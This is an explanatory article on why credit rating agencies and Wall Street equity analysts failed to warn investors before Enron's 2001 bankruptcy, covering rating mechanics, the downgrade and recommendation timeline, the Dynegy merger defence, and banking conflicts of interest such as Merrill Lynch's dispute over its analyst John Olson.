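# Credit rating agencies and equity analysts in the Enron collapse

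## What do rating agencies and stock analysts do, and what was Enron?

Enron Corporation was an energy company in Houston, Texas, that had moved from running pipelines and power plants to trading energy contracts. In 2001 it ranked as the seventh-largest company in the United States and had more than 20,000 employees. On 2 December of that year it became the largest American company to have filed for bankruptcy. Credit rating agencies and stock analysts had been judging its finances for years. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The three major agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, kept Enron in the safer part of their scale until four days before the filing. Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and investment banks and publish recommendations on shares. Of the fifteen main analysts who followed Enron, ten still rated the shares a buy on 8 November,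 when the company announced that it would correct more than four years of accounts.

Both groups were gatekeepers, private parties whose approval others rely on when deciding whether to trust a company. There are three competing explanations for why they gave no warning: they had conflicts of interest, they depended on what Enron chose to disclose, and the agencies may have feared that a downgrade would itself bring the company down. The main official account is *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. The staff closely examined the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. They write that they did not investigate the analysts and agencies in depth, and that they drew on two hearings, the interviews leading up to them and public sources. The report is therefore more reliable on what the analysts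 and agencies said and did than on their reasons. Why gatekeepers fail to give warning also matters for newer ones, such as the private organisations that test AI models and review their developers' safety claims.

### What a credit rating claims

A company can borrow by selling bonds, which promise fixed interest and repayment on a set date. John Moody began publishing letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909, when investors had few sources of information other than bankers and the financial press. The firms that became S&P and Fitch followed by 1924. S&P and Fitch use the same scale, and Moody's uses a variant of it.

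| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, AA, A | Aaa, Aa, A | Investment grade, good quality or better |
| BBB | Baa | Investment grade, lowest category: able to pay, though a bad economy may weaken that ability |
| BB, B | Ba, B | Speculative grade, or "junk": able to pay now, but vulnerable if conditions turn |
| CCC and lower | Caa and lower | Speculative grade: vulnerable now, with some default likely |

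A plus or minus sign (at Moody's, a 1, 2 or 3) divides the categories further, and each step is called a notch. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, or Baa3 at Moody's, and anything below it is called junk. Enron was rated BBB+ and Baa1 at the start of autumn 2001, three notches above junk. An agency can also announce that a rating change is likely. S&P does this by putting the company on "CreditWatch", Fitch by putting it on a "ratings watch" and Moody's by putting it "on review".

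According to default rates given to the Senate, about 20% of bonds rated BB default over fifteen years, compared with 35% of those rated B and 55% of those rated CCC. Fewer than 1% of AAA bonds default over ten years or more. If the BB defaults were spread evenly over the fifteen years, roughly 1.3% of the bonds would default each year, so even a junk rating such as BB is far from a forecast of imminent failure.

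Moody's stressed in its defence that a rating ranks borrowers against one another and guarantees nothing about any of them. Its managing director John Diaz wrote in *Testimony of John Diaz* (2002) that ratings are "a relative measure of risk". Moody's had never rated Enron above Baa, and since 1939 it had publicly defined Baa bonds as having "speculative characteristics as well". This defence is partly fair, since some Baa companies will fail over the years even if the scale is sound. But Diaz also conceded that the market does not expect a very large borrower to default very shortly after holding an investment-grade rating, which is what Enron did.

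A rating contains no advice to buy or sell and no view on the share price. It had nonetheless become more than an opinion by 2001, because the law had built on it. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad defaulted on bonds that no agency had rated, and investment firms took heavy losses. The SEC responded in 1975 with a rule on how much capital brokers must hold. In counting that capital, brokers had to apply a larger discount to bonds below investment grade, and only grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, would count. The SEC never defined the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) sums up its approach as "we know it when we see it". Seven firms had received the status by 2002, but mergers had left only Moody's, S&P and Fitch. (The Congressional Research Service counted ten NRSROs in March 2024.)

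Other lawmakers adopted the term. By 2002, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and rules referred to NRSRO ratings, often to determine which bonds an insurer, a state pension fund or a money market fund could own. Institutional investors, which held about 95% of corporate bonds, had their own analysts, so a rating often mattered to them more as a condition in a rule or contract than as new information. A company whose rating fell below BBB- lost some of its lenders regardless of their own opinion of it.

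### How an agency reaches a rating

The three agencies worked in much the same way. Each assigned a company to one lead analyst, usually with a junior colleague, on a team that covered a single industry. A lead analyst might follow ten to thirty companies. In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002), the record of a March 2002 hearing, Fitch's Enron analyst said he followed fourteen. The analyst read the company's SEC filings and press coverage, met its managers and visited its sites, mainly to assess how comfortably the cash it generated would cover what it owed. Agencies generally also asked the company for information the public never saw: cash flow forecasts, a breakdown of cash by line of business, and a full list of significant liabilities, including those missing from the balance sheet.

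The analyst then proposed a rating to a committee of four to twelve people, which voted. The agencies kept the debate and the names of those present confidential. If the vote set a new rating or changed an existing one, the agency usually told the company before telling the market, and the company could object, which S&P calls an appeal. Appeals took a day or two, and S&P said they rarely changed a rating. A committee met again perhaps every year or eighteen months to confirm or change the rating.

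Enron went through this procedure in its last weeks. *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, recounts that a Moody's committee decided on the evening of 7 November 2001 to cut Enron's rating to junk. At about eight the next morning, the lead analyst called Enron's finance chief to say a press release would go out that day. The finance chief called back with news of up to $1 billion in new capital. Moody's told him that an appeal required truly significant new information immediately, and held the release while it waited. The advance call exists so that a company can correct a mistake, but here it also gave Enron time to improve its financial position before anyone outside heard of the decision.

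### Three kinds of stock analyst

Stock analysts judge whether a company's shares are worth more or less than the market price. Bondholders care mainly about whether the company survives to pay them, because they receive no more than the contract promises, while shareholders own whatever is left after the company pays its debts.

Sell-side analysts, the most visible kind, typically cover several companies in one industry. They join the companies' conference calls, attend on-site presentations and get to know the managers. Their reports describe the business, often estimate its coming earnings and give a target price, and usually end with some version of buy, hold or sell. Taken literally, "buy" means the analyst thinks the share is undervalued, "hold" that it is worth keeping but not adding to, and "sell" that it is likely to fall. But each firm had its own wording, and "buy" was the top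 grade at some firms and the third at others. At Lehman Brothers a "strong buy" was supposed to beat the market by 15% over the next year, while J.P. Morgan's "long-term buy", a step below its best grade, meant the share would keep its value or gain up to 10%. At Salomon Smith Barney "neutral" meant a steady price for twelve months. The firms' clients received the full reports, but most small investors saw only the rating, the earnings estimate and the target price, on the internet or on financial television.

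Buy-side analysts work for the institutions that own shares, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, and advise their employers on what to trade. Independent analysts are a third group. Some sell research by subscription or retainer, mostly to money managers who can afford the fees. Others work for brokers that do no investment banking and earn their income from trading commissions.

### Who paid them, and what they could see

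Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Photocopiers undermined that business because one subscriber could copy the ratings book for everyone else, and from about 1970 the agencies charged the companies that issued the debt, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The usual fee for a simple deal was 0.02% to 0.03% of its size, or $100,000 to $150,000 on a $500 million bond. Frequent borrowers could pay an annual fee instead. By 2001, issuers supplied more than 85% of Moody's revenue.

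Sell-side analysts worked for firms that earned much of their profit from investment banking, which involves selling new securities for companies and advising them on mergers. The companies these analysts covered were often the firm's clients or potential clients. Buy-side analysts' employers, by contrast, lost money on bad advice, and independent analysts' subscribers could cancel.

In 2000 the SEC, worried that favoured analysts were hearing news first, adopted Regulation FD, which bars a company from giving material information to selected outsiders before the public has it. The rule expressly exempted credit rating agencies, which gave them a clear advantage over everybody else. An S&P analyst could ask Enron's treasurer in private for figures that a Lehman analyst could get only if Enron published them. Others relied on this access. One Wall Street analyst told the Senate that the agencies'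 confidence had supported his "buy" rating, because they had inside information about Enron's liabilities and he did not.

The exemption allowed companies to share information with the agencies, however, but did not require them to. Diaz pointed out that Moody's had no investigative authority and did not necessarily receive all relevant information. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, the three agencies gave rather vague answers when asked what companies had to promise. S&P's rating letter called for full, timely and accurate disclosure, but its witness was unsure whether companies signed it. Fitch had a similar, unsigned understanding with companies. Moody's issued a rating only if it was satisfied with the information, but had no specific agreement on what that information must include.

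### Why Enron needed its rating

During the 1990s Enron built an online business that bought and sold contracts to deliver gas, oil and electricity. Someone who buys next year's gas from a trading company has to trust that the company will still exist then. Enron also needed large lines of credit to settle each day's trades. Its credit rating affected that trust, its access to credit and the cost of its borrowing. Greg Whalley, a former president of Enron, told the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the company's business model did not exist below investment grade. Some of Enron's contracts also contained rating triggers, which were terms that made debts fall due or required collateral after a downgrade.

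Trading also worked against Enron's credit rating by making earnings swing widely from quarter to quarter. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Enron set out to meet the agencies' criteria by showing more cash flow, less debt and smoother profits. One method was to sell slow-earning assets such as power plants. Buyers were scarce, so Enron sold many of these assets to entities it had helped create and whose accounts it kept separate from its own. In October 2000, managers told the board's finance committee that about $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets were held by such affiliates. Three experts on accounting and corporate governance told the subcommittee that they knew of no other public company with so large a share of its assets in affiliates of this kind.

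A company could legally keep an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk. An entity with $100 million in assets could thus owe $97 million that never appeared among the company's debts. Enron sometimes failed to meet even this low requirement. In 1997 it found no outside investor to put up the 3% for an entity called Chewco, funded it almost entirely with borrowed money, and left the debt out of its accounts anyway. When Enron corrected this and a related error in November 2001, its reported debt rose by $628 million for 2000 and by similar amounts for each of the three previous years.

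### Fastow's partnerships and the Raptors

From 1999 some of the buyers were partnerships run by Enron's own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, mainly LJM1 and LJM2. The board approved the arrangement, which let Fastow share in the profits of funds that traded with Enron while he was its finance chief. Accountants call such deals related-party transactions. In 1999 LJM2 bought seven poorly performing assets, and Enron booked more than $200 million in earnings and $2 billion in cash flow from the sales. Enron later bought back some of the assets it had sold to the LJM funds at a higher price. Fastow, who had invested about $5 million in the funds, eventually told two directors that he had made $45 million from them.

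The most damaging deals, four structures named the Raptors, hid losses. Enron owned stakes in other businesses that had jumped in value, and it had already counted the gains as profit. If the stakes fell, it would have to report losses. Companies normally protect against this with a hedge, in which an outside party agrees to cover any fall in exchange for a fee. For each Raptor, Enron set up a new entity to act as the outside party. LJM2 put in $30 million, which served as the independent money that the accounting rule required, and received about $40 million back within six months. That left the entity with mainly Enron's own shares, or rights to them.

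If, for example, a stake fell in value from $100 million to $60 million, the Raptor owed Enron the $40 million difference, so Enron reported no loss. But the Raptor could pay only with the shares that Enron had given it. William Powers, the law school dean who led the board's inquiry after the scandal broke, told the U.S. Senate that Enron was "hedging with itself". The company secretary's notes from the meeting where directors first considered the plan record that it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility".

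The arrangement could appear to work only while Enron's share price stayed high. In 2001 both the shares and the stakes lost value, so the Raptors owed more and had less to pay with. Powers put the resulting overstatement of earnings at more than $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, over 70% of what Enron reported in that time. In the autumn of 2001 Enron closed the Raptors, took a charge of $710 million before tax and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It still had an investment-grade rating when it announced the results on 16 October.

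## What did they say about Enron as it fell?

On 16 October, Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million but a 35% rise in core earnings. Its shares closed 2% higher that day, as J.P. Morgan's Enron analyst recalled in *Statement of Anatol Feygin on Behalf of JPMorgan* (Feygin, 2002). The next day, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story of how Enron had used Fastow's partnerships to hide losses and debt. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later.

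### The record from August to December

The counts of "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations below come from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, which used Thomson Financial's data on fifteen large firms. Raymond Niles, the analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, gave the approximate mid-October share price in *The Watchdogs Didn't Bark* (2002), the record of the committee's hearing on the analysts. Dashes mark gaps in these records.

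| Date (2001) | Event | Share price | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Buys (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A week before chief executive Jeffrey Skilling resigns | – | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 13 |
| 17 October | *Wall Street Journal* story on Fastow's partnerships | over $32 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 15 |
| 22 October | SEC inquiry becomes public | $20.65 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | – |
| 24 October | Fastow leaves | $16.41 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 12 |
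| 29 October | Moody's cuts one notch | – | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ | – |
| 31 October | Enron announces a formal SEC investigation | $13.90 | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 10 |
| 1 November | S&P cuts one notch | – | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ | – |
| 5 November | Fitch cuts two notches | – | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | – |
| 8 November | Enron announces the restatement | $8.41 | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | 10 |
| 9 November | Enron and Dynegy announce a merger; Moody's and S&P cut one notch | – | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | – |
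| 28 November | All three agencies cut to junk; the merger collapses | just over $1 | B2 | B- | CC | 4 |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | $0.36 (on 29 November) | – | – | – | 1 |

The agencies cut Enron's rating five times in the twelve days from 29 October to 9 November, taking it from three notches above junk to one notch above. The common summary that they stood by Enron until four days before it failed leaves out these cuts. But Enron was still investment grade, the status on which laws and fund rules depended, so a fund that could own any investment-grade bond was as free to hold Enron's on 27 November as it had been in August. On 28 November the agencies cut Enron to junk, Moody's by five notches in one step, S&P by six and Fitch by more than eight. Investors who watched the direction of the ratings had a month's notice.

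That notice came late. On the last trading day before Moody's first cut, Enron's shares closed at $15.40, 83% below their August 2000 peak. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that the agencies acted only when Enron told them it would use up its bank credit lines, a sign that it was running short of cash. Moody's announcement of 29 October covered access to cash and the fall in equity but not the SEC's inquiry. Fitch called the investigation "an additional uncertainty" on 5 November but expected Enron to survive. S&P wrote on 1 November that Enron had enough cash for now, and its analysts publicly expressed confidence that week.

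Nor did all the analysts say "buy" to the last day. The count fell by five between 17 and 31 October, and Carol Coale of Prudential became the first to go all the way to "sell", on 24 October. The remaining ten kept their buys through the restatement. By 28 November only four did, and at the bankruptcy one buy, seven holds and two sells remained. (Fox News' *Analysts Tell Congress They Didn't See Signs of Enron Trouble* gives eleven buys among sixteen analysts instead of ten among fifteen, which is nearly the same proportion.)

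The number of buy ratings rose from thirteen to fifteen while the shares were falling, which fits the way analysts value shares. They estimate a company's earnings, apply a multiple and compare the result with the market price. If the price falls but the estimate doesn't, the share looks cheaper and the case for buying it gets stronger. This reasoning is sound as long as the earnings are real. In late September, *Phoenix Rising* (Olson, 2001) rated Enron a strong buy for the brokerage Sanders Morris Harris, with a target of $42, 54% above the price of $27.25. Feygin told the Senate that he had thought the lower price more than accounted for the bad news.

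On 8 November Enron conceded that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by $586 million, or about a fifth. None of the ten analysts who still rated the stock a buy changed their rating that day. Feygin saw no need for a further downgrade because the restatement barely changed the figures for the first three quarters of 2001. But Niles told the Senate that certified accounts are the "bedrock" of any analysis, and Enron had just admitted that its certified accounts had been wrong for more than four years. Analysts who relied on those accounts therefore had less reason to trust the 2001 figures too, whether or not Enron had restated them yet.

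### What the four analysts wrote

Four analysts testified in February 2002: Feygin, Niles, Richard Gross of Lehman Brothers and Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB). In mid-October 2001, all four had their firm's highest rating on Enron.

Gross was the most bullish in public. After Enron reported results on 16 October, he said that investors should "rustle up a little courage and aggressively buy the stock". On 22 October Enron held a conference call to calm investors. In a note the next day, which a senator read out at the Senate hearing, Lehman wrote that the call had "deteriorated into an inadequate defense of the balance sheet", but reaffirmed its strong buy rating. In his last report, on 24 October, Gross acknowledged the growing worries about Enron's cash but kept the rating.

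Feygin downgraded Enron from "buy" to "long-term buy" on 24 October, eight days after the company announced its write-down and two days after the SEC inquiry became public (CNN, 2002). His report granted that investors had good reason to hesitate. The next day he wrote that J.P. Morgan had "full faith in the propriety of Fastow's involvement" with the partnerships, although Fastow had just lost his job over them. Feygin told the Senate that "long-term buy" did not mean anyone should buy the shares before Enron had resolved its problems. An investor who saw only the rating on a website would have been unlikely to guess that.

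Niles showed the most doubt. On 19 October Niles and Morton (2001), in *The Balance Sheet Matters; Prospect for Further Writedowns*, warned of more losses but kept the "buy". On 25 October Niles, Morton and Chin (2001), in *Cautious Outlook Near Term, Change to 1S (Buy, Speculative)*, put the chance of a "meltdown", in which other companies would become less willing to trade with Enron and leave it short of cash, at 10% to 15%. Counting the off-balance-sheet entities they knew about, they estimated that debt made up a little over 60% of Enron's capital, against a reported 43%. They thought this manageable if nothing else was hidden. They cut their price target from $55 to $30, based on 14 times expected 2002 earnings of $2.15 a share. The shares were trading at $16.41.

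A "buy" follows from those figures. Suppose the shares would be worthless after a meltdown and worth $30 otherwise. With a 15% chance of meltdown, their average value is $25.50. At $16.41, they would be fairly priced only if the chance were about 45%. The mistake was therefore in the figures themselves, and Niles had reason to distrust them. The 10% to 15% estimate was little more than a guess without answers to four questions about the off-balance-sheet entities, including how large the undisclosed ones were. The same report listed those questions and called on Enron's management to answer them.

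S&P changed its outlook on Enron to negative that same day. On 26 October, with the shares only six cents lower, Niles, Morton and Chin (2001) cut their rating two levels to "neutral" and their target to $14 in *Downgrade to 3S from 1S; Credit Concerns Need to Be Addressed*. They now described the outcome as "binary", with a low value of $10 a share and a high value of $24. The $10 was Enron's book value (assets minus debts) per share, adjusted for the off-balance-sheet entities, compared with $15.66 unadjusted. "Neutral" was supposed to mean a steady price, but the new target was 14% below the market price. Clients with the full report could see that Niles expected a loss, but everyone else saw only a rating and a target that did not match.

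Launer was the last to change his mind. In August, after Skilling's resignation, *Mgmt Depth, Trends Positive & P/E of 16.4x '02, Strong Buy* (Launer, Salles and DeVries, 2001) set a target of $84. On 10 September Launer wrote that there was "no truth" to market talk of a restatement. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, he wrote on 19 October that Enron had fully disclosed the LJM partnerships and that the bad feeling about them would fade. On 29 October he repeated that Enron would not have to restate its accounts, and he expected no material worsening in its credit ratings. Moody's cut Enron's rating that day, and Enron restated its accounts ten days later.

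Jill Sakol, who analysed Enron's debt at CSFB, grew pessimistic before her colleague Launer did. In October she was still fairly calm, and her *Market Flash* of 24 October 2001 passed on management's assurance that Enron had no other arrangements like the one behind the $1.2 billion cut in equity. But on 21 November, after Enron published a new quarterly report, Sakol (2001) wrote in a second *Market Flash* that the debts falling due over the next twelve months were larger than she had expected. She thought it unclear whether Enron could pay them. Two days later, in *Debt Extended, Cash Analysis. Industry Still Trading w/ENE*, Launer and Salles (2001) kept the strong buy with a target of $25, even though the shares had just lost another 28% in a day. Shareholders are paid after lenders, so doubts about whether a company can pay its lenders should worry its shareholders even more, although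 debt and stock analysts ask different questions.

### How coverage ended without a "sell"

None of the four told investors to sell Enron. Launer downgraded it to "hold" on 29 November, when the shares closed at 36 cents. Niles still rated it "neutral" after the bankruptcy. Feygin's and Gross's coverage ended without a final verdict. Feygin's rating was still "long-term buy" when J.P. Morgan suspended coverage on 29 November.

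In late October, Lehman's policy froze Gross's rating of Enron. The bank was advising the energy company Dynegy on its bid for Enron, and its bankers had asked Gross how investors would react. Investment banks keep their analysts apart from their bankers, who know about deals that are still secret. If the bankers need an analyst's help, they bring the analyst "over the wall", and the analyst must then stop publishing opinions on the companies involved. The rule is sensible, because any change of rating could reveal the deal, but it left Gross's "strong buy" in public view when he could no longer withdraw it.

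The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs describes such freezes as lasting until the deal becomes public or fails. The Dynegy deal was public by 9 November and failed on 28 November, but Gross's strong buy stood until Lehman dropped coverage on 7 December, five days after the bankruptcy. Lehman's continuing work for Dynegy may explain part of the delay. The single buy left on 2 December must have been his. At least one of the ten buys on 8 November had therefore been in place since October, so the best-known statistic about the analysts is slightly too harsh.

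The final tally also makes the analysts look more cautious than they were. It covers only ten of the original fifteen ratings, because the other five, including J.P. Morgan's, had disappeared by then. When an analyst stops coverage, the number of buys falls as it does after a downgrade, but investors get no warning. Even the seven holds, taken literally, were advice to keep shares in a company that was filing for bankruptcy.

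### The Dynegy merger as a defence

Both groups later pointed to the planned merger with Dynegy. Dynegy was willing to take over Enron and issue $8.5 billion in new shares, and the oil company ChevronTexaco was willing to commit $2.5 billion in cash. *Testimony of Curt N. Launer* (2002) argued that Enron could have survived with new capital, full disclosure of its debts and slower growth, and that the merger could have provided all three. Launer's bank, CSFB, had no role in the deal, so he was not defending its work. The two companies' willingness to risk so much is good evidence that Enron's survival looked possible in early November.

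The three agencies told the Senate staff that the planned merger was their only reason for keeping Enron at investment grade through 28 November. But they learned of it on or around 5 November, so it cannot explain why Moody's and S&P had cut Enron by only one notch each before then. Even after seeing the terms on 8 November, Moody's told Enron that it was still seriously considering a cut to junk.

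The agencies' explanation also implies that they would have rated Enron junk without the deal. From 9 November, then, BBB- was largely a forecast that the merger would go through. A single grade could not also show that Enron would be junk if the merger failed, but the agencies gave some hint of this in their announcements. Moody's wrote that a large injection of equity would steady the company, and Fitch changed its watch from "negative" to "evolving", meaning the rating could go either way.

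The defence covers even less of what the analysts did. Some of them may have known of the merger when they left their ratings unchanged after the restatement, since the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs gives both 8 and 9 November as the day the merger became public. Feygin heard only a few hours before the formal announcement. Gross knew in late October but could no longer publish. The merger therefore played no part in the buy ratings that all four had in mid-October, after the write-down and the *Wall Street Journal* story.

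The merger does not support Launer's 23 November target of $25 a share either. Divided among Enron's shareholders, $8.5 billion came to roughly $12 a share using the 725 million shares in the reports by Niles and colleagues, or $10 using the 890 million in Olson's. To reach $25 through the merger, the Dynegy shares that Enron's shareholders were to receive would have had to more than double in value.

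By then Enron's deal with Dynegy was in doubt. On 19 November Enron disclosed that S&P's cut to BBB- ten days earlier had set off a demand for $690 million. The agencies had not known about this trigger, and Enron's managers told S&P that they had not either. S&P reaffirmed BBB- the next day because it thought Enron could cope with the payment. Over the following week the agencies heard that Enron and Dynegy were renegotiating, and on 28 November they learned that the new terms gave Dynegy more ways to withdraw and brought no additional cash from the banks.

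## Did investment banking business bias the stock analysts?

The four analysts who testified in February 2002 all worked for banks that earned money from Enron, and all four denied under oath that this had affected their ratings. Banking income could still influence an analyst's ratings without anyone telling him what to write, because it could affect his pay, how a company treated him and whether he kept covering it.

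### How deals affected research

A bank earns nothing directly from its analysts' reports. It covers their cost partly from commissions when clients trade and partly from investment banking. Howard Schilit, who ran an independent research firm, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that banks generally charged 6% or more to underwrite, or sell, a company's new securities. At 6%, a $500 million offering earns the banks $30 million. A company choosing among several competent banks has little reason to pick one whose analyst criticises its shares.

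Bonuses passed this pressure on to the analysts. A bonus made up most of an analyst's pay, perhaps more than 75%, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. All four witnesses said that their bonuses depended on their firm's overall profit. That link alone is weak, because a single client rarely changes a large bank's profit by much. But Gross had told the committee's staff before the hearing that his bonus also depended on the trading commissions Lehman earned in the industry he covered, and on how much he had helped its investment bankers evaluate or put together deals. An analyst paid on those terms has more to lose from a quarrel with a big client.

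Commissions encourage optimism even at a broker that does no investment banking, because a "buy" rating may interest any client, while a "sell" interests mainly those who already own the shares. If the bank's own funds or its largest clients own a lot of the stock, a downgrade can also cost them money.

No rule required banks to separate analysts from investment bankers, and the separation did not stop companies from learning of downgrades before investors did. The SEC found in 2001 that analysts at six of the nine banks it surveyed gave companies and their own bank's investment bankers advance notice of rating changes. In a March 2001 memo, J.P. Morgan's head of European equity research told analysts to make any change a company requested unless they could argue against it. Feygin said the memo's instructions did not apply to the bank's American analysts.

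### What Enron offered the banks

Enron made about 30 securities offerings in 2000 and 2001. J.P. Morgan may have earned as much as $100 million from gas trades with Enron that worked much like loans, and it advised Enron on the Dynegy merger. Banks had also reportedly invested in Fastow's partnerships: $25 million from Wachovia, $22 million from Merrill Lynch, $15 million from CSFB, and $10 million each from Lehman and from Citigroup, which owned Salomon Smith Barney. By that account, three of the four witnesses worked for firms with money in the partnerships.

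Most of the $22 million reported as Merrill's investment in the partnership LJM2 was probably its employees' own money. In a written statement to the Senate, Merrill Lynch (2002) put the firm's own investment at $5 million and that of 96 employees at about $16.6 million, which together come to about the reported total.

The bankers had commercial reasons to take part. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, testified that Fastow had all but threatened to stop using banks that refused to invest. In a document quoted in a U.S. Senate statement, Merrill employees who wanted the firm to lend to LJM2 argued that Fastow was "in an influential position to direct business to Merrill".

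It is less clear that these stakes influenced the analysts. Confidentiality agreements barred the banks from discussing the partnerships with their analysts, and the four witnesses said they had not known what positions their firms held. *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2002) quotes an email in which a J.P. Morgan Chase banker wrote of the disguised loans that "Enron loves these transactions because it can hide debt from its equity analysts". The debt was hidden from the bank's own analyst too. Banking income could change a rating only if someone put pressure on the research department, and the best-documented case of that comes from Merrill Lynch.

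### Merrill Lynch and John Olson

In early 1998 Moody's warned Enron that it might downgrade the company because of its growing debt. To prevent this, Enron planned to sell $750 million of new shares. It asked only Merrill for advice, so Merrill expected to lead the sale. Then Fastow called to say that Merrill would have no part in it. In a memo of 18 April, two Merrill bankers, Rick Gordon and Schuyler Tilney, told the firm's president, Herbert Allison, that Fastow had said the decision was "based solely on the research issue". A senator read the memo out at a U.S. Senate hearing.

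The "research issue" was John Olson, Merrill's Enron analyst. He rated the shares neutral for the near term but positive for the long term, and he got on badly with Skilling and with Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay. The bankers apparently also noted in the memo that every bank in the offering had a "buy" rating on Enron, according to CNN/Money (2002), which cited the *New York Times*.

Allison phoned Enron at the bankers' request, and Merrill joined the offering in May as a co-manager. Olson left the firm in August, and his successor gave Enron a higher rating. The Irish Times' *Merrill Lynch replaced analyst sceptical of Enron* names the successor as Donato Eassey. In January 1999 Tilney wrote to Allison that Enron's animosity had faded and that the company had given Merrill two large new assignments, with expected fees of $45 million to $50 million.

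Merrill denied that it had compromised its research. Olson kept his neutral rating until he left, so Merrill regained its place in the offering without changing the rating. His successor did not publish a rating until November, later than the Senate staff's word "immediately" suggests. That rating was "accumulate", the same grade Olson had given Enron in October at his new firm. Investment Executive's *U.S. senator says Merrill Lynch helped Enron cook books* quotes a Merrill official's testimony that Olson's departure was "not in any way connected" to his work on Enron. The official attributed the departure to a reorganisation that put similar energy companies under one analyst.

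The best of these arguments is that Olson himself rated Enron "accumulate", which suggests that a sceptic could honestly have raised the rating that autumn. But this does not account for the memos. Enron punished Merrill for its research, the bankers took the complaint to the firm's president, and after the analyst left they reported that relations had improved. Merrill's witness also conceded that companies commonly considered research when choosing a bank.

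Merrill argued that Enron was too small a client to matter, with average fees of $8.2 million a year out of $3.5 billion. Levin pointed out that Merrill's staff had described Enron as the key to its Houston office. The pressure came from the bankers who depended most on Enron, and Enron could be very important to them even if it hardly affected the firm's profits.

Olson never changed his rating while at Merrill. Merrill's rating rose because another analyst took over. If a company can influence who covers it, the analysts who remain may sincerely believe in the company and truthfully swear that nobody pressured them, but their ratings as a group will still be too high.

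### Retaliation against critics

Companies could also punish analysts without going through the bankers. Thomas Bowman, the head of a professional association for investment analysts, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that companies complained to an analyst's employer, sued, ignored the analyst's questions on conference calls or stopped returning calls. Regulation FD offered little help because it covers only material information. A company could still explain minor details to the analysts it liked and not to the others.

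Such access was particularly valuable at Enron because its accounts explained so little. Thomson Financial's research director, Hill (2002), told the Senate in *Enhancing Analysts Independence and Improving Disclosure to Investors* that analysts had almost nothing to work with except Enron's past earnings and its own guidance about the future. An analyst who lost access would find it harder to question that guidance.

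John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, cited a survey in which 61% of analysts said they had suffered retaliation for negative research. His examples were threats of dismissal and pay cuts, which come from employers, so the figure includes pressure from the analysts' own firms as well as from the companies they covered. It is also a poor measure of how often retaliation happened, since an analyst threatened once in a long career would count.

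Two men who turned against Enron in August 2001 lost their jobs, though neither was a stock analyst. Daniel Scotto, a bond analyst at the French bank BNP Paribas, cut his recommendation from "buy" to "neutral" on 23 August and called Enron's securities a possible "source of funds", a hint to sell them. Smith reported in *Ex-Analyst at BNP Paribas Warned His Clients in August About Enron* that, by Scotto's account, he then advised clients more bluntly on a conference call, and within days the bank demoted him and put him on leave. The bank dismissed him three days after Enron's bankruptcy, citing a lack of documents to justify his absence.

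Scotto blamed his departure on the bank's wish to keep Enron's business, while BNP Paribas said his departure had nothing to do with his research. The order of events supports Scotto, but most of the details come from him, and he later sought at least $100 million in damages, according to GlobalCapital's *Former BNP Research Head Seeks $100M From BNP Paribas*.

Chung Wu, a broker at UBS PaineWebber in Houston, emailed several dozen of his private clients in late August and suggested that they "take some money off the table". *Chung Wu Sues PaineWebber Over Firing* recounts that an Enron executive alerted the firm and Wu's branch manager then fired him. The manager also sent clients a retraction. According to InvestmentNews' *UBS manager who supervised whistle-blowing Enron adviser retires*, the firm said that Wu had broken a rule requiring a supervisor to review such messages first. Wu had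 also not told clients that he was contradicting the firm's own analyst. These were real grounds for discipline, but the firm acted on a complaint from the company he had criticised. His case is better evidence of Enron's influence over a brokerage than of bias in its research.

### Evidence from other companies

Analysts were optimistic about almost every stock. Hill testified that for several years about a third of recommendations had been strong buys, a third buys and a third holds. Sells and strong sells together never reached 2%. Most institutions understood "hold" to mean "sell". Between January 2000 and January 2002 the S&P 500 index of large companies fell from about 1,500 to about 1,100, but the average recommendation on those companies remained a "buy".

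On 8 November, ten of the fifteen analysts rated Enron a buy. That is two-thirds, the usual proportion for any company, even though Enron had just admitted to overstating its profits for years. The mid-October ratings, when all fifteen said "buy", were more unusual. If each analyst had independently had a two-thirds chance of saying "buy", all fifteen would have done so only about once in 440 cases. But their ratings were not independent, because they all used the same accounts and heard the same management. Their agreement could therefore have come from a shared mistake as easily as from shared incentives.

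The clearest evidence of dishonesty comes from Merrill's internet analysts. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated their recommendations from 1999 to 2001 and published their emails in April 2002. The analysts rated InfoSpace and GoTo.com a long-term "buy", and no worse than "neutral" for the short term, while privately calling InfoSpace a "piece of junk" and seeing "nothing interesting" about GoTo.com "except banking fees". Their head, Henry Blodget, once threatened to start rating stocks "like we see them, no matter what the ancillary business consequences are". After he reported that his group had helped with 52 deals worth $115 million to Merrill, his minimum cash bonus rose from $3 million to $12 million. Merrill settled the case for $100 million.

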